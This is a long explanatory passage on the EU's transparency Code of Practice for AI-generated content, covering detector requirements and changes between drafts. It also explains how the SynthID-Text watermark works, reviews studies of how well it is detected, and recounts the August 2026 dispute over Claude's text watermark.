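There is a decent argument for the restriction, since someone can lose a grade or a job over a false alarm, and many people would treat a weak signal as proof. However, the list of experts includes educational organisations, where false accusations of cheating seem most likely. Verifying someone's identity does not ensure that they understand error rates. Giving everyone the result along with its uncertainty would be less drastic. In December, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) required detectors to report confidence scores. Google asked for this requirement to be dropped,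 and the final version does not include it.

A signatory that restricts access is unlikely to get into trouble with the authorities, because the Commission has found the Code adequate. But the Court of Justice could still decide that text is not "detectable", as Article 50(2) requires, if its readers can't detect anything.

### A separate detector for every provider

Signed metadata follows an open standard, but most watermarks depend on a secret key, which is needed both to embed the watermark and to detect it. Publishing the key would help people remove or forge the watermark, so each provider tends to keep its key private and run its own detector.

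Suppose a voter receives the campaign clip about the hospital after a messaging app has stripped out its metadata. The watermark has survived, but she doesn't know whose detector to use. Trying them all is tedious, and each extra detector makes a false alarm more likely. If 50 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, and their errors were independent, about 40% of genuine videos would set off at least one.

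Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, providers mainly have to publish instructions for reaching their watermark detectors. By the deadline, each must have adopted at least one of these solutions:

- a standard access method, through which a checking service can send a file to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers
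- a "signpost", which is a second mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join
- anything else that works comparably well.

With a signpost, the voter's app could go straight to the right detector. But anyone who can read the signpost can probably also remove it, and the voter would then have to try every detector. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concedes that a public mark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempts it from the tests against deliberate attack. A forged signpost does less harm than a missing one, because it only leads to a detector, which should find no watermark.

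The other solutions don't depend on a readable mark, but a service that doesn't know where a clip came from may still have to query many detectors. Companies can also choose different solutions. The Code of Practice aims for these to work with one another, but a single place to check any clip may still be some time away in February.

In its comments on the December draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, argued for decentralised checking because a central website would force people to leave the app where they found the content. This seems right, since few people will copy a suspicious clip into a government portal. The final Code encourages signatories to help build detection directly into platforms but does not require it.

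### Tests without a pass mark

Before a signatory puts its system on the market, and regularly afterwards, it must test its marks and detectors. To test reliability, it measures error rates on unaltered content of varying length, size and subject, and on content without its mark. To test robustness, it repeats the measurements after common alterations, such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, printing and scanning a picture, and filming a screen. It must also consider plausible attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content.

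Bontcheva and colleagues apply the four tests to the marks as a set, so a watermark that survives a screenshot can make up for metadata that doesn't. This is sensible, but free-form text has only one mark, and if that mark fails, no other can make up for it.

The Code sets no maximum error rate for any of this. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that common benchmarks don't exist yet and that providers will at first rely on their own methods. Two companies could each report that they detect 95% of marked images, one after light compression and the other after heavy cropping, and the figures would be little help in judging whose watermark was better. Schmitt and colleagues had complained that Article 50 gave engineers no way to verify a mark. The Code only partly fixes this, because it specifies what to measure but not what score is good enough.

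Signatories must also train the relevant staff and keep a high-level description of how they carry out the measures. Authorities can request this description and access to the marks and detectors. Companies do not have to publish their test results, although WITNESS (2026), in its submission on the second draft, listed public reporting among four areas that needed strengthening. So outsiders who want to know how well a mark works will often have to test it themselves.

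### Labels and the EU icons

The section for deployers mostly covers how a label looks and where it goes. The label's main element must be the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in another language if national law demands it. The AI Office has designed three free icons: one with the word "generated", one with "modified", and a basic one to which deployers can add their own text or a link to more information. User tests in several member states found that people noticed and understood the versions with a word more easily. Deployers may use their own icon if it meets the same specifications.

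In a video, the label must reappear after any interruption, such as an advertising break, and where possible at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, though deployers may use a recognisable sound instead if they explain it to the public. In a text, the label can go near the headline. Films and exhibitions have more freedom and can, for example, put the label in the credits or on the ticket.

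Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on those standards to justify leaving a reviewed text unlabelled. Other deployers need a policy for human review, but the Code of Practice doesn't require them to document the review of each text. An authority that doubts whether anyone read a particular article may find a good policy but no record that anyone followed it for that article.

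### What changed between the drafts

The authors began work in November 2025 with 187 written submissions from a public consultation, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in the process. Several requirements became weaker or more flexible along the way:

| Measure | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required "where necessary" | Optional | Optional, and not enough on its own |
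| Publicly readable watermark | Not mentioned | Required in images, audio and video | One of several ways to make detectors work together |
| Detecting AI content without a mark | Required of certain model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Recording the history of the content | Required where possible | Optional | Optional |
| Tool for adding a visible label | Required, and on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |
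| Marks built into open-weight models (models that anyone can download) | Required | Marking at the model level encouraged | Marking at the model level encouraged |

When they released the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues explained that they had made measures voluntary where they went beyond the Act. For fingerprinting and logging, they also cited trade-offs with privacy and security, the difficulty of using these methods at scale, and cost. WITNESS had supported the December version and called layered marking feasible and appropriate as it stood, but wanted the Code to keep personally identifiable information out of marks by default.

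Google objected even to the optional version. It argued that the Act requires only what the state of the art allows, so nobody should expect a company to use logs to make up for weaknesses that current marks share. This is not quite convincing, because Recital 133 lists logs and fingerprints among the acceptable techniques, which makes them part of the state of the art too. The better objection is that a log of everything a chatbot writes also records what its users have been doing. The final text limits any log to outputs, gives users control over what is logged and how long the provider keeps it, and specifies that the measure is not a general commitment to retain prompts.

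The public watermark, by contrast, only appeared in March. The drafters argued that if a platform strips the metadata, a public mark can still lead people to the right detector and to the missing record. Google wanted the requirement deleted, arguing that it "manifestly exceeds" Article 50(2), and complained more generally that the draft put interoperability ahead of robustness, security and trade secrets. The Act does require interoperability, so the drafters had a legal basis for demanding some solution to separate detectors. But the Act names no technique, and the final compromise is consistent with that. As a result, a clip without metadata may also lack a mark that leads people to the right detector.

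Google got its way on some other points. A provider can now buy its marking technology from a firm that hasn't signed the Code, and a watermark no longer has to be detectable from a fragment of the content. On larger matters it did not. Google wanted a single mark to be enough, free detectors to be voluntary at most, and the measures on testing and documentation to be removed or made optional. (With so many participants, it is impossible to tell how far any one company caused a change.)

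The change affecting open-weight models may matter more than either of the better-known changes. WITNESS considered marking during training critical for these models, because once a developer releases the weights, anyone can generate content outside the law's reach. The objections are mainly technical. Google regards marks at the model level as less robust and worse for output quality, and Bontcheva and colleagues had themselves noted in December that such a mark is inherently insecure, because its key has to be hidden in the model that everyone downloads. Even so, a weak mark would help detect content from the users, probably most of them, who don't bother to remove it.

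WITNESS had objected that the March draft contained privacy safeguards for watermarks and logs but none for signed metadata, the most widely applicable kind of mark. The final Code of Practice partly addresses this objection. It discourages sensitive information in the optional part of the metadata but does not ban it by default. Where such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, the Code requires compliance with data protection law.

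### What a signature is worth

A company must sign a whole section and can't choose individual commitments within it. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a senior executive has to sign, and early signatures depended on the Commission and the AI Board finding the Code adequate, which they did on 8 and 9 July 2026. A signatory can withdraw by letter but then loses the benefits of signing.

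If a company signs the Code, enforcement will focus on whether it adheres to it, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. If a company doesn't sign, different national authorities will assess its measures individually, according to the Commission. The company may also have to carry out a gap analysis against the Code, but this is not formally a penalty for not signing, since only a breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine.

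However, signing gives the authorities an argument against any company that then skips a "will" measure, because Bontcheva and colleagues describe these measures as necessary for a signatory to comply with Article 50. Following all of them still does not guarantee compliance. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds nothing to the obligations in the Act. That is plausible for watermarks and detectors but less so for staff training. A provider whose marks worked perfectly would not seem to breach Article 50(2) just because its engineers had never attended a course.

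### Who signed and who didn't

Google signed the code anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The signatures of the large model developers matter far more than the total number of signatories, because smaller apps can rely on those developers' marks and detectors. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose image models other firms build into their products, may be as important for pictures as the better-known developers are for text. It signed both sections of the code, but the six large companies signed only the section for providers. When they publish their own deepfakes, such as in advertising, they will have to show in some other way that their labels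 comply.

The deployers' list is more varied and includes Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and some Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The count is somewhat inflated because local offices of two advertising and media agencies, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the 219 entries.

Several large providers were missing from the European Commission's list of signatories in November: Apple, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Adobe's absence is the most surprising, because it helped found C2PA, which develops the main standard for signed metadata. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance had not signed either. Any of these companies may mark their output well, and some may sign later. Until then, the authorities will have to judge each company's marks individually, without an agreed benchmark.

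## Google's SynthID-Text: how a text watermark works and how well it is detected

The Code of Practice relies on watermarks alone for text that people copy out of a chat window. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that only one published method has reached consumer products on a large scale. That method is SynthID-Text, which Google announced for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. In October 2024, *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) announced that developers could use it with any language model. Anthropic bases the watermark in its Claude models on the same method. The published version of SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark.

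### How a language model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* uses the opening "The weather today is cold and", which the model might continue with "grey" (50%), "overcast" (30%), "gloomy" (15%) or "cloudy" (5%). After "The capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability goes to "Berlin", so the program almost always picks it.

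A text watermark can change either the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens or the random draw that selects one. The best-known early scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes the probabilities. According to Souverain, the program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and raises the scores of the green tokens. The finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and a detector that can reconstruct the lists counts them. The drawback is that the watermark slightly changes what the model writes. Nemecek and colleagues describe this drawback as modest but measurable, usually as a rise in perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

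SynthID-Text acts on the draw. It replaces part of the ordinary randomness with values that the provider can recalculate later from a secret key.

### A tournament between candidate words

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the Google paper in *Nature* that introduced the method, describe these steps for each new token:

1. The program combines the last four tokens with the secret key to compute a number called a seed.
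2. From the seed it calculates a row of zeros and ones for every token in the vocabulary, with one value for each round of a tournament. Without the key, these values look like coin tosses.
3. It draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and a likely token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher value for that round goes through, and chance breaks ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

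Raschka's weather example has three rounds and these values:

| Word | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the draw produces the pairs cloudy–grey, overcast–grey, gloomy–overcast and grey–grey. The first and third pairs are ties, which "cloudy" and "overcast" happen to win. "Grey" beats "overcast" in the second pair and meets itself in the fourth. In the second round, "grey" wins a tie against "cloudy", while "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" then wins the final by one to zero, so the text continues with "grey", which has two ones out of a possible three.

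In the published algorithm, the key fixes only the zeros and ones. The candidates and the tie-breaks stay random, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. Raschka's comparison of the key to a fixed random seed that makes the model choose the same word every time is a helpful simplification.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Fortunately, the program can skip the matches and calculate each token's chance of winning. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for one round:

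new probability = p × (1 + g − r)

Here p is the token's old probability, g is its value in that round, and r is the total probability of all tokens whose value is one. In the first round above, "grey" and "cloudy" have a value of one, so r is 0.55. The probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 72.5%, and that of "overcast" falls from 30% to 13.5%.

This is a big change for one word, but a different key, or four different preceding tokens, could just as easily have favoured "overcast". Over all possible keys, g and r both average one half, so the new probability averages p. Dathathri and colleagues show that this holds for any number of rounds as long as each match has exactly two competitors. They call this version non-distortionary and report using it in Gemini. A version with more competitors per match leaves a stronger watermark but somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

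A provider doesn't use all possible keys, and with a single key, the same four tokens always favour the same next words. Within one response, this could push the model into repetitive loops, so the program leaves the watermark off whenever a four-token sequence recurs. In the configuration that Dathathri and colleagues mostly tested, the program deletes its record of those sequences when the response ends. Different answers to the same question therefore become somewhat more alike, though each is as good as it would be without the watermark.

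### What the detector counts

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It splits the text into tokens, uses the key to recalculate each token's zeros and ones, and averages them.

Text without the watermark is written without using the key, so each value in it is effectively a coin toss and the average should be close to one half. Watermarked text should have a higher average. The provider sets a threshold above one half based on how many false alarms it will accept. A plain style or small vocabulary does not in itself raise the score, whereas classifiers based on style may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

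### Why short and predictable texts are hard to detect

A tournament with a single round is enough to work out how strong the signal is. If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a zero only when both have zeros, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner's expected value is then 3/4. If the draw picks the same word twice, there is no real contest and the expected value is 1/2. The chance of drawing the same word twice is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the words. Putting these together gives the formula that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, use:

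expected value = 3/4 − 1/4 × (sum of squared probabilities)

In one 200-token text, the model always chooses between two equally likely words, while in another, one word always has a probability of 99%. An unmarked text of that length would contain 100 ones on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of about 7.1.

| | Two equally likely words | One word at 99% |
|---|---|---|
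| Chance of drawing the same word twice | 50% | 98% |
| Winner's expected value | 0.625 | 0.505 |
| Expected number of ones | 125 | 101 |
| Standard deviations above chance | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | about 89% | about 1.4% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 117 ones. Most texts of the first kind pass it, but texts of the second kind pass it barely more often than unmarked texts do.

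Longer texts are easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. The expected number of extra ones grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows with the square root of length, so a text must be four times as long to score twice as many standard deviations above chance. The nearly certain text would need about 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel, to score as high as the freer text does with 200.

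This idealised calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, that the model has the same freedom at every step and that the tournament has one round. Real prose mixes free choices with forced ones. If half of the 200 tokens were free choices and half were forced, the expected score would be 1.8 standard deviations above chance, below the threshold of about 2.3.

Further rounds add less and less evidence, because once a round has favoured "grey", less freedom of choice remains for the next. With two equally likely words, the expected value drops from 0.625 in the first round to about 0.609 in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that the average signal never rises from one round to the next. In their tests on a small Llama model, going from 20 rounds to 30 made almost no difference to detection (88.2% against 88.4%), and on a Mistral model the last five rounds slightly reduced it.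 They got better results by weakening every round so that some freedom remained for later ones.

How well the watermark can be detected therefore depends heavily on what people ask for. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) recommends the method for long and varied responses such as essays, theatre scripts and emails. It predicts weaker results for questions like "What is the capital of France?" and for requests to recite a Wordsworth poem. Detection also depends on the model. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and training on human feedback can make them more certain still. According to the Code of Practice, its 200-token minimum is expected to fall as watermarking methods improve, but if models become more certain, detection could require longer texts.

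### Google's test on Gemini users

Google itself ran the largest test of whether the watermark harms quality. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal share to the ordinary one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

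A large drop in quality that ordinary users would notice is therefore very unlikely, but the test is weaker evidence about subtler harm. The rates include only people who clicked, and someone may well click thumbs-up on a program before finding a bug in it. Google also ran the test itself and published only the overall result, so outsiders can't break it down by type of task. The mathematics already implies no average loss for a single response, so the experiment mainly checked that this held in a live product.

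Google published the data from a smaller test, which makes it easier for others to check. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, gave to 3,000 questions. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark added 0.57% to the model's time per token.

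Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on open models rather than Gemini. SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, an earlier method that also works through the random draw, especially where the model had little freedom in choosing words. They suggest letting the detector decline to answer when the score is unclear, which reduces errors but leaves some people who submit a text without an answer.

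### An outside test on two open models

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a test of the non-distortionary version of the public SynthID-Text code on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one response with the watermark and one without it, both from the same random seed. As a control, they generated a second unwatermarked response from a different seed to measure how much ordinary answers to the same prompt differ. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Before starting, they set the largest difference they would count as no real change.

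For prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new seed:

| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Watermarked answer's win rate (0.5 means no preference) | 0.501 | 0.515 |

In these comparisons, another language model compared the texts in each pair in both orders and rated most pairs as ties. Human readers might notice differences that the model missed, but they found no significant ones in Google's smaller test either.

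The results for code were less clear. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of unwatermarked ones. On Llama the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a loss of 3.1 points. The watermark seems to have reduced correctness on Llama, because the confidence interval for the loss excluded zero and changing the seed caused no comparable drop. The interval also extended slightly past the five-point limit that Nemecek and colleagues had set in advance, so the test can't rule out a loss that large. Two models are too few to tell which result is more typical.

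They then tested for the watermark with the simple average described above, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the unwatermarked outputs. In prose, this method detected 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens on both models. At 400 tokens, it detected 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama.

In a set of 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each, 100 of them from a watermarked model, the detector would flag 39 of those 100 and, if the 1% rate also held for human writing, 9 of the other 900. About four in five flags would be correct, compared with one in four for the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. But the detector would miss 61 watermarked essays, so a clean result would lower the chance that an essay was watermarked only from 10% to about 6%.

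Detection barely worked on code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well the scores separated marked from unmarked samples, on a scale where 0.5 is pure chance and 1 is perfect. Full-length prose reached 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama, whereas code reached only 0.55 and 0.57. Syntax and convention leave the model few choices, and the programs were short, with fewer than one in a hundred reaching 200 tokens on Gemma. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. No detector could tell those apart, however good it was. (The Commission exempts source code from marking anyway, so this matters more for other rigid formats, such as short factual answers.)

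### How far the detection rates carry over

A detection rate of 39% looks poor at the Code of Practice's minimum length of 200 tokens. But the figure depends heavily on the setting. Chen and colleagues used a similar count of ones, shorter texts and a stricter false-positive rate, all of which should either leave detection unchanged or make it harder. They still detected far more:

| Test | Model | Tokens | False-positive rate | Detected |
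|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 0.1% | 75% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 150 | 0.1% | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 150 | 0.1% | 51% |

The detection rates probably differ because some models and prompts left more freedom in choosing words than others. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the largest model had the lowest rate, as expected if larger models are more certain of the next word. However, they tested it on 96 story prompts and the two smaller models on web text, so size may not be the reason. A company could meet or miss almost any detection target by choosing the test prompts.

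A better detector might also find more watermarked text. Dathathri and colleagues normally used one trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, and report that it outperforms the simple average. Giving some rounds more weight than others seems to add little, as *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports results close to those of the simple average. But it is harder to calculate in advance how often a trained detector will raise a false alarm. *TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a competing watermark, instead used a conventional statistical test for SynthID-Text, noting that a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation.

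*Watermarking* (2026) points out, in discussing how to audit compliance with Article 50, that even a well-measured average gives no guarantee about the next text. A teacher checking one essay needs to know how reliable the detector is for essays of that length and kind, which an overall rate doesn't show.

How well a text watermark works may also depend on the language, which would be a problem for a law that applies in 24 official languages. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. Nemecek and colleagues used only English prompts in their own tests, but they cite evaluations of text watermarks in 11 languages that found that both quality and detectability varied.

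None of these detection rates describes Gemini or any other deployed product. A provider can choose its own number of rounds, detector and threshold, and can switch the watermark off where the text is too predictable. Many services also speed up generation by using a small model to propose several tokens at once, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine this with the watermark, but one may slow the model down and the other may make the watermark harder to detect.

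### Checking Gemini's text from outside

Outsiders can look for some watermarks without the key, because a fixed key favours the same words whenever the same tokens precede them. A tester repeatedly asks the model to choose between a few words, varies the tokens just before the choice, and checks whether the word frequencies shift. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that such a test reliably found SynthID-Text on a Gemma model that the researchers had watermarked themselves. The test found no sign of the watermark in the version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google offered to developers, a result consistent with Google's statements at the time.

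A negative result doesn't prove that there is no watermark, though. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows that a small change to the code can hide a working watermark from this test. If the program includes the prompt in its record of earlier sequences, it omits the watermark in the places the test checks. Desyatirikov's planned test on Claude was inconclusive.

Developers who build on Gemini have had trouble finding out whether its text carries a watermark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone who runs a small game in the EU asked this to document compliance with Article 50(2). The first answer was that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. A correction in August 2026 stated that the text does carry a watermark. A later reply confirmed that no public or self-service tool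 can check text from Gemini's developer service. Google's detector portal accepts only images, video and audio, and the open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google was developing text support for another detection service but gave no release date.

Google's watermark alone is therefore not enough for the game's developer, who also needs a way to detect it. Google may reserve its text detector for verified experts. The developers in the forum thread had asked specifically how market surveillance authorities could check the text, but the reply mentioned no arrangement for them. A private one could still exist.

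## Claude's text watermark and the dispute of August 2026

Google watermarked text in the Gemini app for two years without much public argument. That changed when Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced a version of the same method for its own text. Nemecek and colleagues call the episode, to their knowledge, the largest real-world test of how the public responds to AI watermarking.

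### From a help page to cancelled subscriptions

Anthropic announced the watermark by updating a help centre page, on 10 August 2026 according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduced the page a day later. According to the page, every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August would watermark its text and, where supported, add signed metadata to its files. This would apply worldwide, in Anthropic's own apps and in products that other companies build on its models. Users would not be able to turn the watermark off.

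Thousands of people joined the online discussion within days. The most prominent complaint was that a watermark would inevitably make generated code worse. Gizmodo reported that some Claude users admitted they wanted to keep their AI use from clients or teachers who expected human work. Business Insider reported on 14 August that some users were cancelling their subscriptions. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement, and the trade publication Subscription Insider also saw no evidence of significant losses.

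Anthropic replied to its critics the same day with a set of questions and answers, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). It still referred to "future Claude models", so the protest seems to have begun before users had any watermarked text from Claude to judge.

Tools advertised as removing the watermark appeared within hours, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). One of them collected more than 10,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

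By early December, the help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed 19 models, all with text watermarks. They included models from before August, for which the law's grace period ended on 2 December. Six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Changing these settings is the closest that developers who use those six models can come to turning the watermark off.

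Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can ask for access. Selected companies that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act can also ask. Anyone can check a file's signed metadata with a free tool, but someone who receives a suspicious email can't check its text.

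### Four complaints and the evidence that could settle them

Nemecek and colleagues reduced the dispute to four claims by users and compared them with the company's assurances. They took the claims from press coverage and widely read discussion threads and did not estimate how many people held each one.

| Complaint | Anthropic's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark makes the output worse | It has no practical effect on quality or content | Output from the same Claude model with and without the watermark |
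| It secretly identifies users | It carries no identifying information | An independent audit of how Anthropic manages its keys |
| It is easy to remove, so it is useless | Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a complete rewrite will | Standard editing tests, run against Anthropic's own detector |
| Nobody can escape it | The same | The same |

They then sorted the claims by who could test them. Anyone can test some of them with public tools, some need the company's cooperation, and some need auditors or standards that don't exist yet. A claim can fall into more than one group. Researchers can learn a lot about the method by running the public SynthID-Text code on an open model, but they can't learn which settings Anthropic uses in Claude this way. They suggest that much of the August argument came from treating evidence about the method as evidence about the product, or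 the reverse.

### Does the watermark make Claude worse?

The evidence on the method itself mostly favours Anthropic. Neither Google nor Nemecek and colleagues found a measurable loss of quality in prose, though the latter found a small loss in code on one of two models.

Much less evidence exists for Claude itself. Anthropic reports that its internal tests showed no impact on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures. It also cites Google's experiment on Gemini users, which measured a different company's product. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they can't obtain the same model with the watermark switched off. Anthropic could supply both versions by changing little more than a setting.

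Anthropic says that, in code, it doesn't apply the watermark where only one exact output is correct, such as after "2 + 2 =". This could mean that the software switches the watermark off whenever the next word is predictable enough, or only that a nearly certain word wins the tournament regardless of the key. A predictability cutoff might leave a large share of Claude's output unmarked, and no provider discloses whether it uses one or how much text goes unmarked as a result.

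Neither reading gives much reason to expect broken programs, because the published method doesn't, on average, make a wrong function name more likely. A test on the actual product would still be useful.

The people who had led the drafting of the Code of Practice also defended watermarking, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed. A Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI output worse.

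This reply doesn't fit Claude very well. The Code justifies the threshold by how reliably a detector works, not by the quality of the text. Anthropic also watermarks all text from supported models, so the threshold wouldn't protect Claude's users if marks did harm short answers. The design of the watermarking method is a better reason for reassurance.

Anthropic says that Claude's watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, which would raise the price. Anyone can easily test this by inspecting the text character by character and comparing token counts, and community checks so far agree with Anthropic. The suspicion had some basis, because in 2025 users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI described them as a by-product of training.

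### Identification, removal and the missing off switch

The complaint about identification is the hardest to resolve. The published version of SynthID-Text holds no information about users, and Anthropic rules out tracing a text to a person, an organisation or a chat. But a company could in principle give each customer a different key, and no test on the text would expose this. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can therefore prove their case unless an independent auditor inspects the keys.

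Nemecek and colleagues argue that two of the complaints are incompatible, because a mark can't be both easy to remove and impossible to escape. Published research contradicts both in their extreme form. Paraphrasing an entire text greatly weakens the signal, while changing a few words usually leaves it detectable. How much editing it takes to make the mark undetectable depends on the length of the text and on the detector's threshold, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

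The two complaints are easier to reconcile if they concern different people. Someone determined to deceive can put the text through another tool, while Anthropic gives an ordinary subscriber with nothing to hide no option to receive unmarked text. The subscriber's complaint is about this lack of choice and needs no experiment to support it.

Anthropic also suggests that whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated is debatable. That is fair if a person rewrote it, but a text rewritten by another AI is still AI-generated, even though it no longer carries Claude's mark.

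### Is the lack of verification the real problem?

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the main governance failure is not the watermark but the fact that nobody outside the company can check what it says about it. Their reasoning is that people who receive assurances they can't test will assume the worst. Contradictory complaints, unproven removal tools and cancelled subscriptions are then what one should expect, and better public education wouldn't prevent them. They propose five remedies:

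- Companies release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score rather than a bare verdict.
- They disclose their settings, including any cutoff below which they leave words unmarked.
- Accredited auditors inspect the keys and the detector's error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the company alone.
- Everyone tests watermarks under the same protocol and reports the results by language and type of content.
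- Providers agree on a common way to submit a text to each of their detectors.

A company can do the first two by itself. Publishing the settings would reveal nothing about the key, and it wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because the attacks that work don't use the settings.

The case for this is strongest where a detector's result could harm someone. Suppose a press officer writes a statement in German and has Claude translate it into English. A journalist with access to the detector finds the mark and reports that an AI wrote the statement. The detector worked correctly, but the journalist drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have generated or processed the text. The press officer could contest the finding only with evidence that Anthropic controls. How often such mistakes happen is unknown.

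The lack of verification explains the August protest less well, because Google had given similar unverifiable assurances since 2024 and drew far less attention. An audit also would not have pleased the customers who were afraid of being caught, since a watermark that everyone trusts would be worse for them.

The paper also overstates the institutional gap. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the Code of Practice commits companies to detection systems but specifies none of the missing safeguards. However, the Code requires signatories to test their marks and detectors, to give authorities access to them on request, and to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The AI Office could therefore examine Claude's watermark without waiting for a new institution, though this would do little for public trust unless the Office published its findings.

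Since the paper appeared, Anthropic has also given some independent researchers access to its detector. They could run the editing tests that Nemecek and colleagues ask for, and measure how often the detector flags human writing that Claude has only polished. Both tests would be much more informative if the detector gave scores and Anthropic let the researchers publish their results.

### How Claude's marks compare with the law

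Anthropic presents the watermark as compliance with the AI Act, but it applies to a lot of text that the Act, as the Commission interprets it, does not require providers to mark.

| | What the EU rules ask | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Marks on output from systems offered in the EU, or whose output people use there | Marks worldwide |
| Translations | No mark | Marked |
| Source code and its comments | No mark | Marked where the model has a free choice, for example in comments |
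| Text under 200 tokens | No watermark, under the Code | Marked, though often too short to detect |
| Checking the text | Access for people who come across it, but the Code lets providers restrict text detectors to experts | Private preview for selected organisations |

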